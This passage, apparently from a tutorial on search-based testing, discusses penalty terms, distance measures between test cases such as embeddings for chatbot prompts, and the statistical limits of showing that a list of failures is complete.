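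A penalty can also be too strong. With r = 0.6 and β = 2, it raises the score at 0.8 to about 0.13. Safe inputs from 0.9 upwards have a score of only 0.1, so the search returns one of those, and a tester might conclude that 0.3 was the only failure. It's safer to use the penalty only to guide the search and to record every run with a negative f, whatever its penalty.

The choice of distance d matters even more. In a driving simulator, d could compare two tests by their settings, such as the weather and the speeds of the cars, or by the resulting movements. Two rear-end collisions, one in rain and one in sunshine, may be far apart in their settings even though the braking system failed in the same way both times.

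Texts are harder to compare. Suppose a shop's chatbot must never promise a refund more than 30 days after a purchase. Two questions with hardly a word in common can lead to the same false promise. Changing only "40 days" to "20 days" in one of them makes the promise correct. Testers can instead compare embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text's meaning. This lets them recognise many paraphrases, but the list of failures then depends on which differences in meaning the embedding captures.

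No setting of the penalty can prove that the list is complete. Experiments by Clement and colleagues show how easily a search can miss failures, because they used a MILP solver to check the result. On Robot Arm, training called the solver an average of 9 times with gradient search and 7 times with regions. Every call before the last successful one either returned a violation that the search had missed or ended without an answer. When a system can only be run, no equivalent check is available.

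Random tests allow at least a statistical claim, using the same formula as RF-ProVe. If 1,379 new random tests reveal no further failure, the tester can be 99.9% confident that fewer than 0.5% of such tests would reveal one. This doesn't apply to tests chosen by an optimiser, and it gives little information about rare failures. In the pole-balancing experiment of König and colleagues, one policy failed from 12 of 100 million random starts. A tester would need about 25 million random tests of that policy for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.
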